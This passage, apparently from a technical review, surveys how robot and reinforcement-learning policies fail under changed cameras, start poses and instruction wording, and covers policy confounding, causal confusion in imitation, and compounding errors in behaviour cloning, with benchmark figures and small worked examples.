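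The second test kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to ask for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the robot carried out the original task. This is a stronger test than a blank instruction, which shows only that the policy doesn't need the words. When the goal changes, a policy that relies on the scene will do the wrong task.

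When Fei and colleagues turned every camera image black, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies depended on vision. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts using the wrist camera. This helps explain why new lighting did so little harm to some models, since the wrist camera is close to the objects, where lighting changes have less effect. Under new lighting, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell by 11 points with a wrist camera and 27 without one.

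The wrist camera may also account for much of π0.5's success with a moved outside camera. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) masked the wrist camera during training and testing. They fine-tuned π0.5 only on the usual outside view. It succeeded in 91.1% of attempts from that view but 16.8% on the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks, where π0.5 reached 70.6% in IndustrialVLA-Bench. The two versions were fine-tuned differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

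The wrist camera is a separate weak point. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) moved the wrist camera and left the outside camera in place. On LIBERO's long tasks, π0.5 succeeded in about 40% of attempts after small and medium shifts and 5.2% after large ones. A robot can therefore pass the LIBERO-Plus camera test and still fail when someone knocks its wrist camera out of place.

Newer models use their instructions but depend too much on the exact phrasing. IndustrialVLA-Bench also tested the six systems on LIBERO-Para, which rewords each instruction without changing its meaning, and success fell by 16 to 45 points. Rewording couldn't have had this effect if the systems ignored their instructions.

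A policy can also use one part of an instruction and ignore another. Tsagkas and colleagues trained policies on a real robot arm with two combinations of skill and object, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm. They then tested the swapped combinations, for example by asking the robot to rotate the banana. Each attempt could earn one point for choosing the right object, one for performing the right skill and one for finishing the task. Over four such pairs, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the trained combinations and 38.2% on the swapped ones, where choosing the right object alone would earn 33.3%. In most swapped trials, it chose the right object but repeated the skill it had learned with that object.

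Tsagkas and colleagues' own model, w²VLA, receives the skill and the object as separate inputs and scored 91.7% on the swapped combinations. On LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instructions did not lower its score, but this is weak evidence about the policy itself, because a separate planner turns every rewording into the same command before the policy receives it.

### Two changes at once

A robot moved to a new room may face a different background, different lighting and a slightly different camera position all at once. Fei and colleagues therefore applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each of the 15 pairs. If each change reduced success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, the success rate for a pair would be

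predicted success = (success with A × success with B) / success with neither.

The next table compares this prediction with the measured rate, using OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% as the success rate with neither change.

| Pair of changes | First alone | Second alone | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and start pose | 57.3% | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Camera and background | 57.3% | 85.8% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
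| Background and image noise | 85.8% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Start pose and image noise | 39.1% | 71.5% | 28.8% | 22.2% |
| Layout and lighting | 71.8% | 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

All 15 pairs did worse than predicted. The largest shortfall, 13 points, came from combining a new camera position with a new background, although a new background did little harm alone.

Fei and colleagues express the shortfall as a covariance between the two changes among successful runs. With s for a success rate, their measure works out to

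(s_AB × s_neither - s_A × s_B) / (s_AB + s_A + s_B + s_neither)²,

which is negative exactly when the measured rate is below the predicted one. They report a significant interaction, with a p-value below 0.05, for 12 of the 15 pairs. With 15 tests, a few of these could be due to chance, and only five pass a strict correction for the number of tests. The case for a general effect rests more on all 15 pairs pointing the same way.

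Fei and colleagues attribute the extra harm from combining changes to the model's internal features, which mix the effects of different changes. Limited tolerance for error would produce the same pattern. Suppose a grasp works as long as the gripper is within 2 cm of the right place, and a new background and a new camera position each shift it 1.2 cm in the same direction. The grasp works with either change alone but fails with both, because the gripper is then off by 2.4 cm. Losing a backup view could also add to the harm, for example when a moved outside camera leaves the policy relying on a wrist image that is also blurred.

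Testing each change separately makes a robot look more reliable than it will be when several changes occur at once, so testers should also run the combinations most likely to occur in use.

### Retraining on varied scenes

Fei and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by training on altered scenes. They replayed the recorded actions from LIBERO's demonstrations in these scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, collecting more than 20,000 new demonstrations. They used these to fine-tune a version of OpenVLA-OFT already trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together.

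| Change | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Start pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |

The score with changed start poses improved by only 8.6 points, probably because the new demonstrations varied six other things but not the start pose. The improved score was still slightly below the 31.9% of the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT models, which were each trained on one group of tasks. The result shows that training with new cameras, lighting and backgrounds doesn't help much with new arm positions, but it doesn't show that training with new arm positions would fail.

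Training data is also much easier to make for a new camera angle than for a new start pose. The correct movement stays the same when the camera moves, so a simulator can replay an old demonstration and record it from the new angle. But if the demonstration is recorded as relative movements and the gripper starts 10 cm further left, replaying it leaves the gripper about 10 cm to the left of the object. Someone has to demonstrate the task again from the new pose, or a planner has to work out new movements.

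The camera score of 92.8% mostly measures success between familiar viewpoints, because the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees. The benefit also seems to depend on the model and its cameras. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on the LIBERO-Plus camera data with the wrist camera masked, it scored 74.7% on the camera tasks. From the usual viewpoint, it succeeded only 78.7% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the version trained on that viewpoint alone.

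### Camera remedies from 2026

Three methods from 2026 go beyond simply adding more viewpoints to the training data.

Heo and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and correct its images. A second network redraws each image from the moved camera as the training camera would have shown it, at about 30 images per second. In simulated tests with an external camera moved by up to 15 cm and 60 degrees, this raised π0.5's average success from 69.9% to 94.5%, compared with 87.2% for fine-tuning π0.5 on extra viewpoints. The method requires the camera's old and new positions, so it is better suited to a camera that someone has deliberately moved and measured than to one that has slipped unnoticed.

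Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, have the policy estimate the camera's position itself. Their method, CamVLA, predicts the movement as it would look from the camera, along with the camera's rotation R relative to the robot's base. It then converts one into the other:

movement for the robot = R × movement seen from the camera.

The camera's location doesn't affect this calculation because the movement is a difference between two points, and moving the camera sideways shifts both points equally. Only an error in R can send the arm in the wrong direction. With the real camera shifted by 15 degrees, the estimate of R was off by 9.4 degrees on average, which would make a 10 cm movement miss by about 1.6 cm. The policy can correct such a miss when it next receives an image, but in these tests the robot carried out 20 predicted steps between predictions, which took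 two seconds.

The third method trains the policy to act the same way from different viewpoints. Huang and colleagues give it two pictures of the same moment from different cameras. They minimize

error from view 1 + error from view 2 + weight × disagreement between the two predictions.

Huang and colleagues penalized disagreement between a policy's predictions for two views of the same moment. This raised success on the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks to 87.2%, from 79.8% with the extra pictures alone. When they compared predictions for different moments instead, success fell to 25.8%, so both views need to show the same moment.

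Both of the last two methods raised success on real robots, in tests without a wrist camera.

| Method and camera position | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| CamVLA on π0, usual position | 190 of 300 | 237 of 300 |
| CamVLA on π0, shifted 15° | 48 of 300 | 88 of 300 |
| CamVLA on GR00T N1.7, usual position | 194 of 300 | 242 of 300 |
| CamVLA on GR00T N1.7, shifted 15° | 44 of 300 | 99 of 300 |
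| Matched views, training positions | 80 of 90 | 79 of 90 |
| Matched views, new positions | 48 of 90 | 67 of 90 |

CamVLA roughly doubled the number of successes after a 15-degree camera shift, but the robot still failed in about two-thirds of attempts. CamVLA also did better from the usual camera position, so some of the gain has little to do with the shift. In simulation, with training viewpoints 45 degrees apart, giving CamVLA the true camera position raised success only from 21.2% to 26.3%, so a better estimate of that position wouldn't solve the rest of the problem. Li and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the unfamiliar appearance of the scene.

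Matching the views helped only from new camera positions, as expected of a method that targets the camera. The gain varied across the three tasks. Successes out of 30 rose from 26 to 30 for closing a laptop lid and from 5 to 14 for taking headphones off a stand. Attempts with the headphones often failed because the new camera position hid the thin headband, and matching the views can't recover that missing information.

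The method doesn't help with every new viewpoint either. In simulation, Huang and colleagues trained with a restricted range of cameras and tested outside it. Matching the views helped with new distances, rotations and positions around the table. But with the camera 15 degrees above the usual view, matching did worse than ordinary training on the same pictures in both training runs.

### What might help with the start pose

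None of these methods corrects anything when the arm starts in a new pose, because the images are already accurate and the policy needs different movements. A policy can also be much more sensitive to one change than to the other. In Tsagkas and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus tests, changing the camera cut the w²VLA model's success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%, but changing the start pose cut it only to 59.9%.

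That start-pose score is far above π0's 6.0%, although w²VLA has only 56 million trainable parameters and no large-scale training on robot data. However, the simulator gave w²VLA the exact outlines of the objects, which makes the task easier. OTTER, another small model, didn't receive these outlines and still scored 47.6%, compared with 71.2% or 77.2% in the unchanged setup, depending on its image encoder. Large-scale robot training may have helped π0.5, but these results suggest that it isn't necessary for moderate success from new start poses. Both small models receive the arm's last eight states along with the images, which might help them track where the arm is, but Tsagkas and colleagues didn't test this separately.

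For a job that always begins from rest, an engineer may not need a better policy, because an ordinary controller can use the robot's joint-angle sensors to move the arm to the usual start pose before the learned policy takes over. The policy itself has to handle a new pose if something blocks the way to the usual one, or if it has to continue a half-finished task from wherever another controller left the arm, as in relay evaluation.

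## Finding cues that work only on the policy's usual path

A policy that fails from a new starting state may have had no practice there, or it may have learned a rule that was correct on every path it used to take but is wrong on the new one. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The robot takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine, so it enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room but comes back with copies, because it has learned to make copies whenever it is in that room.

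Suau and colleagues call the cause policy confounding. Because the robot habitually used the corridor, its presence in the printer room always meant that someone wanted copies. This stopped being true as soon as the robot had to leave its usual route.

### A maze with a signal at the start

The main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. A green or purple signal indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. It always observes its location but receives the signal only in the starting cell, so it also gets its last ten observations as a memory.

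Early in training, the agent has to remember the signal all the way to the goals. The agent then settles on one path for each signal, along the top for green and along the bottom for purple. After the first move, the agent's location shows which signal it received, so the policy no longer needs the memory.

To test this, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, so the agent slides from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. The slide doesn't change which goal is correct, and the agent could have taken the same route in the original maze. But agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal.

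To find the reason, the researchers took the agent's ten observations in each cell, switched only the signal from green to purple, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the switch changed them a great deal in the top-right cell, near the goals. After 30,000 steps it changed them less, and after 100,000 it had no effect there, although its effect in the starting cell had grown. The agent had learned to use the remembered signal near the goals and then stopped using it there.

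### Enough everywhere, or enough on the usual path

Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy uses. Suau and colleagues call Φ a Markov representation if two conditions hold for every state s and action a:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(next Φ | s, a) = P(next Φ | Φ(s), a)

Φ(s) lets us predict the reward and the next value of Φ as accurately as the whole state does. In the maze, the original signal and the current location are enough for this together, but neither is enough alone.

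A π-Markov representation has to meet the same conditions only in the states that the policy π visits and for the actions it takes there. Under the trained policy, location alone is enough after the first move. (A policy that never moved would need no information at all.)

The two definitions give different results when someone sets the location instead of observing it, which is written as do(location) in causal inference. The next table shows the reward for reaching the green goal, ignoring the penalty for each step and assuming the two signals are equally common.

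| How the agent got to the green goal | Chance that the signal was green | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| It followed its trained policy | 100% | 1 |
| Someone placed it there | 50% | 0 |

The location is the same in both rows. Under the trained policy, it carries information about the signal, because the signal determined the first move and the first move determined the path. Placing the agent by hand cuts that connection. A representation is confounded by the policy if, for some state and action,

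R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch appears in the predictions of the next Φ.

Confounding can also make a useless input look useful. If the agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the number of steps taken determines its position. A policy could then choose every action from the step count alone, and a delay of one step would put all its later moves in the wrong places.

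### Key2Door and Diversion

Key2Door shows how a policy can depend on where the agent starts. The agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it always starts near the key, so it has the key whenever it approaches the door. In the test it starts close to the door and heads for it without the key.

The false association is strong long before the policy performs well. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how often the agent has the key when it is in the cell next to the door, using a version of the task in which the agent can observe whether it has the key.

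| Chance of taking the best action at each step | Share of visits to that cell with the key |
|---|---|
| 50% (random movement) | 83.2% |
| 60% | 93.1% |
| 70% | 98.2% |
| 80% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

Diversion shows that the problem can occur without memory or hidden information. The agent crosses a two-row grid and receives eight binary numbers, seven for its column and one for its row. Its usual path stays in the top row, so the row number never changes and the policy learns to ignore it. A diversion sign then forces the agent into the bottom row, where it needs a different action.

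### Which training methods formed the habit

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN on all three tasks with 10 random seeds each, and tested the agents on the altered versions throughout training. PPO's return on the altered versions rose at first, then fell as the agent committed to one path. DQN reached the best return on both the original and altered versions and kept it.

The paper attributes the difference to the data each algorithm learns from. PPO learns only from runs of its current policy, while DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences that includes paths taken by earlier policies. With a buffer of 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, DQN's performance in the altered T-Maze also declined, because the smaller buffer had filled with recent, nearly identical runs.

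More random movement helped in two of the three tasks. With the small buffer, DQN kept its performance in the altered T-Maze if it continued to take random actions 10% of the time. PPO kept its performance if random actions replaced 20% of its own. Both changes also helped in Diversion, but neither was enough in Key2Door.

The table above suggests why. Key2Door has only two moves, so an agent that acts randomly 20% of the time can still take the best move 90% of the time. It then reaches the door without the key in at most about one in a thousand visits. Random noise therefore rarely creates the situation the agent needs to practice, whereas starting some episodes next to the door would create it in each of them.

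Suau later traced PPO's failure to one step in its training code. PPO weights each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the average for what the policy takes to be the same state. He proved that

advantage = (1 - p) × (return - average return of the alternatives),

where p is the probability of that exact state and action, given the part of the state that the policy uses. Routine events therefore get small weights and rare events get large ones.

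Suppose a policy uses only location and picks the best action 90% of the time. Moving toward the door has a return of 1 but an advantage of only 0.006 with the key, and a return of 0 and an advantage of -0.994 without it. If training used raw returns, every routine arrival would strengthen the habit of moving toward the door at full weight, and an arrival without the key would do nothing to correct it. With advantages, routine arrivals barely change the policy, and the rare mistake has a large effect on it.

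Most PPO implementations then rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes this effect. PPO did well on the altered versions of all three tasks without the rescaling, but failed the altered Key2Door with it. Larger batches also helped agents trained on raw returns in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze.

Turning off the rescaling is easy to try, but Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and warns that the change isn't guaranteed to work. All three tasks are small grid worlds designed to produce policy confounding, so they show that it can happen and how, but not how common it is.

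### Memorized moves and game timers

Atari games provide evidence from a larger setting. Early versions of the standard Atari test software started every game in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado and colleagues exploited this with a program called the Brute, which records the action sequences it has tried, repeats the best one so far and occasionally tries a random change.

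With sticky actions, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at each step instead of executing the new one. A sequence that needs 20 changes of action to all happen on time would succeed with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that responds to what is on the screen can correct for the delays.

| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
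|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders in the ordinary games. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score on every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. However, the agents were both trained and scored with sticky actions, so the results show which methods need a predictable game but not whether a DQN policy trained in the ordinary game had memorized its moves. To test for that, a tester would have to train the policy without sticky actions and add them afterward. Even then, a small drop wouldn't prove memorization, because *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework that turns sticky actions on by default, found that they usually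 lower the scores of learning agents somewhat.

Varying the start is a weaker test for memorization. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still fully predictable after the first state, so a program like the Brute can still do well.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found another kind of cue in the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward depends on how far right the character has moved. As the character moves right, the on-screen timer advances and the background clouds slide backward. Maps of the pixels that influenced the network highlighted both the timer and the clouds.

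Such maps can't show how much a policy depends on a cue, so Song and colleagues also changed what the agent saw. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which contains the timer, could reach the target reward of 5,000 on the training levels. When they covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are only 8% and 11%, but they are two to three times the typical variation between training runs (40 points of reward), so the scoreboard probably did some harm.

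"Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning" uses the term observational overfitting for reliance on features of the observation that have nothing to do with how the task works. One of its experiments used a simple control problem, keeping the physics fixed and adding irrelevant numbers to the observation. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number added, so quadrupling that number would about double the gap.

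### Causal confusion in copied policies

A cloned policy can learn false cues from demonstrations. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

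The light is an effect of braking, but the network treats it as the cause. In the T-Maze, the agent's own behavior created the false association, but in a copied policy the association comes from the demonstrator's behavior and stops holding when the copy takes control.

The usual sign of causal confusion is that extra information improves prediction but makes control worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier simulated-car experiment that compared a network that received the car's recent positions with one that didn't.

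| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Adding the demonstrator's previous action to the observations reproduced causal confusion in five simulated tasks. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted held-out actions better but earned lower rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of causal confusion the copycat problem.

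de Haan and colleagues also developed a way to find the false cue. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets and compare the returns. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, so they don't try them all. They fit a simple formula that gives each input its own effect on the return, then keep the inputs that help. In MountainCar and in Hopper, this found the right inputs within tens of episodes. It needs inputs with separate meanings, and it did worse on MountainCar when the researchers mixed the inputs together. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, look for false cues by changing the starting state instead, which requires neither a reward nor further help from the demonstrator.

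### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Policies trained by imitation still have this problem. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests by copying an expert planner. Its typical error on recorded flights was only 0.02 meters per second, but it failed all 60 missions when it controlled the drone.

To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from a different moment and measured how much the policy's velocity command changed. For comparison, the expert's commands at two such moments typically differed by 1.13 meters per second.

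| Input replaced | Change in command (m/s), all inputs | Change in command (m/s), last command withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Last command | 0.85 | not applicable |
| Measured velocity | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Camera image | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Goal | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The policy was repeating its last command and ignoring the trees and the destination. This works on recorded flights because the expert's command hardly changes from one moment to the next. When Lee retrained the policy without giving it the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead and again completed no missions.

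After further training with corrections from the expert, a version with neither input did respond to the image and the goal, but it flew poorly. It completed 13.3% of 180 missions, compared with 21.1% for the best policy that kept every input, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee trained each version only once, so retraining could change these figures.

Real robots have similar trouble with inputs that describe their own bodies. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies relied too heavily on the arm's measured position and overfitted to the paths in their demonstrations. Policies without this input succeeded in 85% of attempts at new heights, up from 0% with it, and in 64% at new horizontal positions, up from 6%. Removing the input requires cameras that show everything relevant to the task, so it may not suit every robot. *BPP* (2026)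 also notes that giving robot policies a history of observations often makes them worse.

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the cue was the color of the background. A robot had to pull a book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but most of the horizontal ones had a white background. On a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and succeeded in 44% of attempts. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

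A benchmark can contain the same flaw as the T-Maze. *ReMem-VLA* (2026) tested robot memory on a block-rearranging task and found that different scenes led to visibly different movements, so a policy could work out what to do next without remembering anything. The researchers made the movements the same in every scene so that the task required memory.

### Changing one thing at a time

These experiments suggest a procedure for finding false cues. The tester first looks through recordings of ordinary runs for inputs that always change together, such as location and signal, or last command and next command. Any such pair may contain a false cue. The tester then checks that the task would still be possible with a different start, cue, elapsed time or route, and changes each of these separately.

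A policy's failure from a new start can have more than one cause, so the tester needs a matched pair of starts. In Key2Door, the tester could start the agent next to the door, once with the key and once without it. If the agent succeeds with the key and still heads for the door without it, the policy is using location as a proxy for having the key. If the agent fails both times, it probably never learned to act in that cell.

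The tester changes only the suspected cue. If the cue is irrelevant to the task, the action should stay the same. The tester should also change an input that the task does require, such as the signal in the T-Maze, and check that the action changes.

When a cue normally goes with one task, pairing it with the instruction for another shows whether the robot follows the cue or the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) pairs the instruction for task A with the visual cue for task B, and vice versa. Its shortcut rate is the share of attempts in which the robot goes for the task that matches the cue. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of 100 of these mismatched trials. If it attempts the cue's task in 70 of the other 80, the cue explains most of the failures. If it does so in only five, most failures have some other cause.

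The size of the change in action can mislead, because swapping one input may create a combination of inputs that never occurs, and a network can respond erratically to such combinations. Lee therefore also checked the direction of the change. When the last command was replaced with one from another moment, the drone's new command was typically within 0.31 meters per second of the expert's action at that other moment, which is what copying would produce.

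A swap test should also include states that the policy reaches by itself. On the expert's flights, one of Lee's later policies hardly responded to a swapped image (a change of 0.02 meters per second). On states from its own flights, the typical change was 0.17 meters per second, and in the most affected tenth of cases it was at least 1.41.

To check whether a policy relies on **elapsed time**, the tester can make the agent wait before it begins or change only the clock it observes. If either change ruins performance, the policy may be using the clock or repeating a memorized sequence. Sticky actions test for a memorized sequence. Waiting is a fair test only if nothing else changes in the meantime. In a game with moving enemies, waiting also changes the state. In the T-Maze, where the memory holds ten observations, a pause partway through could push the signal out of memory and make the task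 impossible for any policy.

A tester can change the route by forcing a detour to a state the policy normally visits. If the policy acts correctly in that state after its usual route but wrongly after the detour, it is relying on something that only the usual route guarantees.

The tester should record the policy's actions as well as its return. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language-model agents that can call tools such as a search engine. It notes that an irrelevant cue may lead an agent to search unnecessarily, ignore the result and still answer correctly. The study compares how often the agent picks the tool with and without the cue, which reveals the habit even when the score doesn't change.

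The results of the four tests are most useful together.

| New start | Changed cue | Changed time | New route | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Action follows the cue | Passes | Fails | The cue stands in for something the usual path guaranteed |
| Fails | No effect | Passes | Fails | Too little practice in those states, or a cue not yet tested |
| Passes | No effect | Fails | Passes | The policy uses a clock |
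| Fails | No effect | Fails | Fails | A memorized sequence, or a policy that is weak in general |
| Passes | Action follows the cue | Passes | Passes | A shortcut that has not yet caused a failure |

The fourth row needs one more test that shows the policy a false image while the true state stays the same. If the policy is replaying a memorized sequence, its actions will not change.

These are probable explanations, and a policy can have several faults at once. The explanations can also be hard to tell apart, as in the relay tests on the Humanoid robot. Suau and colleagues interpret those failures as a simple form of policy confounding, in which each agent had overfitted to its own posture. But a takeover changes both the route and the posture, so the failures would look the same if the agents had merely never practiced in other postures.

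When the final policy fails a test, running the same test on copies saved earlier in training can help identify the cause. If an earlier copy passes, the likely cause is a habit formed late in training. In the T-Maze, for example, PPO did better on the ice early in training than it did later, so the agent had lost an ability. If every copy fails, the policy probably never had the experience it needed. After any repair, the tester should repeat the cue test on the remaining inputs, since the drone policy replaced one shortcut with another as soon as it lost the first.

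## Stopping small errors from compounding in policies learned from demonstrations

A cloned policy can fail even when it doesn't rely on a false cue. Training measures its prediction error on states that the demonstrator visited, but once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which states it visits. How fast small errors compound depends on the system, the policy and the kind of action it takes.

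### Quadratic and exponential growth

The classical bound, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010, counts wrong actions. Suppose that on the demonstrator's states the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, that a run lasts H steps and that each step can cost at most 1. In the worst case, the first wrong action takes the policy somewhere it has never been, and it pays the full cost from then on. The expected extra cost is then at most

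ε × (H + (H - 1) + ... + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2,

which is never more than εH². With a 0.1% chance of error, the extra cost is at most about 5 in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the bound.

The closed loop can also make errors in a robot's movements grow. If each step enlarges an existing error by 10%, the error is 117 times its original size after 50 steps and about 13,800 times after 100. An error of 0.1 millimeters would reach about 12 millimeters and then 1.4 meters. If the policy also makes a new error at each of 50 steps, all equal and in the same direction, their combined effect is 1,164 times that of a single new error.

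Better prediction does little against growth of this kind. Halving every error delays the same failure by only about seven steps.

### Why discrete actions are easier

For discrete actions, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives an even better result than the quadratic bound. When a policy is trained with the log loss, which penalizes it for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability, a long task may be no harder to imitate than a short one.

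Both results assume that the policy can learn to match the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this assumption fails for continuous actions. A chess policy can choose the demonstrator's exact move, but a robot policy that should turn a joint by 10 degrees may turn it by 10.01, which counts as an error. The error probability ε is then 1 however well the policy was trained, and the quadratic bound allows complete failure.

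For example, if a learner estimates a curve from n exact points, and the curve's slope never exceeds 1, the typical error falls to about 1/n, but the learner still has no chance of matching the curve exactly at a new point. Rounding actions to a fixed set of values would make exact matches possible, but the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

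Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that correct errors on their own, not only in unstable ones like the pole on the cart. Their assumptions seem to favor the learner. The difference between two runs that receive the same actions shrinks exponentially, both without control and with the expert in control. The expert is deterministic and responds smoothly to the state, and the demonstrations contain no noise.

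The learner, however, doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't experiment. Its policy must also be "simple", meaning it responds smoothly, uses only the current state and adds the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state.

A version with two state variables, x and y, and two actions, u and v, is enough to show the problem. With one choice of numbers, the system is one of these:

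System 1: next x = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, next y = -0.6x + 0.2y + v

System 2: next x = -0.9x + 0.6y + u, next y = 0.2y + v

Both settle at zero if nobody intervenes. In System 1, x would grow by itself, but a positive x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back.

Every demonstration starts with x = 0. The expert chooses u = -0.6y and v = 0, which keeps x at zero while y shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The expert does the same in both systems, so the demonstrations can't be used to tell which one the learner faces.

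Near zero, a smooth policy that copies the expert has to use u = ax - 0.6y. The number a is its response to x, which no demonstration shows. The y terms now cancel, leaving

System 1: next x = (1.4 + a)x

System 2: next x = (a - 0.9)x.

By copying the expert, the learner has removed the pull from y that kept System 1 stable.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's response to x | -1.4 | 0.9 |
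| Responses that make x shrink | Between -2.4 and -0.4 | Between -0.1 and 1.9 |
| Change in x per step when a = -0.25 | × 1.15 | × -1.15 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so no value of a makes errors in x shrink in both systems. The best compromise is a = -0.25, which makes errors grow by 15% per step in both. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both systems but would not copy the expert.

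The full construction also includes a source for the first error in x. Half of the runs start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The resulting small error leaves x slightly away from zero, where the learner can't tell from the demonstrations what to do.

The general theorem covers behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning and any other method that learns only from the demonstrations and returns a simple policy. For each such method there is a system in which the execution error is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the achievable prediction error, up to a ceiling. This is a worst case, so errors don't necessarily grow exponentially in every robot task.

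The result also depends on the policy being simple. A policy with a clock could alternate between a = -1.4 and a = 0.9. One of these values cancels x, so the error grows at most 2.3-fold and disappears within two steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a system built this way. As training continued, the prediction loss of ordinary behavior cloning fell while its execution error rose. Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight of its predicted actions at a time. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy because the system damped their effects and no feedback magnified them.

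### Unstable systems and spread-out demonstrations

When a system is unstable without control, even a sophisticated policy may not stop errors from compounding. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some of these systems the error can double at every step until it reaches a ceiling, whatever the learning algorithm does and even if the policy has a memory. An error that starts at one millionth of the ceiling reaches it in 20 steps. Their proof requires many state variables, at least 43 for a 100-step task, and several strategies avoid the problem in a system with only one.

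The expert in these systems can recover from errors, but the demonstrations show too little of how. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behavior cloning works if the expert's states spread smoothly in every direction around its usual path. The execution error is then at most the prediction error times a factor proportional to H, plus a small term for poorly covered states. The guarantee requires an expert that corrects disturbances, a smooth policy and a small prediction error, but the system doesn't have to be stable without control.

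In the two-system example, one demonstration that started with x = 0.1 would show how the expert responds to x. But a skilled demonstrator rarely strays that far, so the data may not contain the correction the learner needs.

### Averaging the network's weights

The easiest remedy requires no new demonstrations and no change in how the robot acts, but it addresses only the errors that come from noise in training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) made imitation as easy as they could. The expert, a deterministic SAC policy, demonstrated walking with the simulated Walker2d robot in 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, and the learner used the same type of network.

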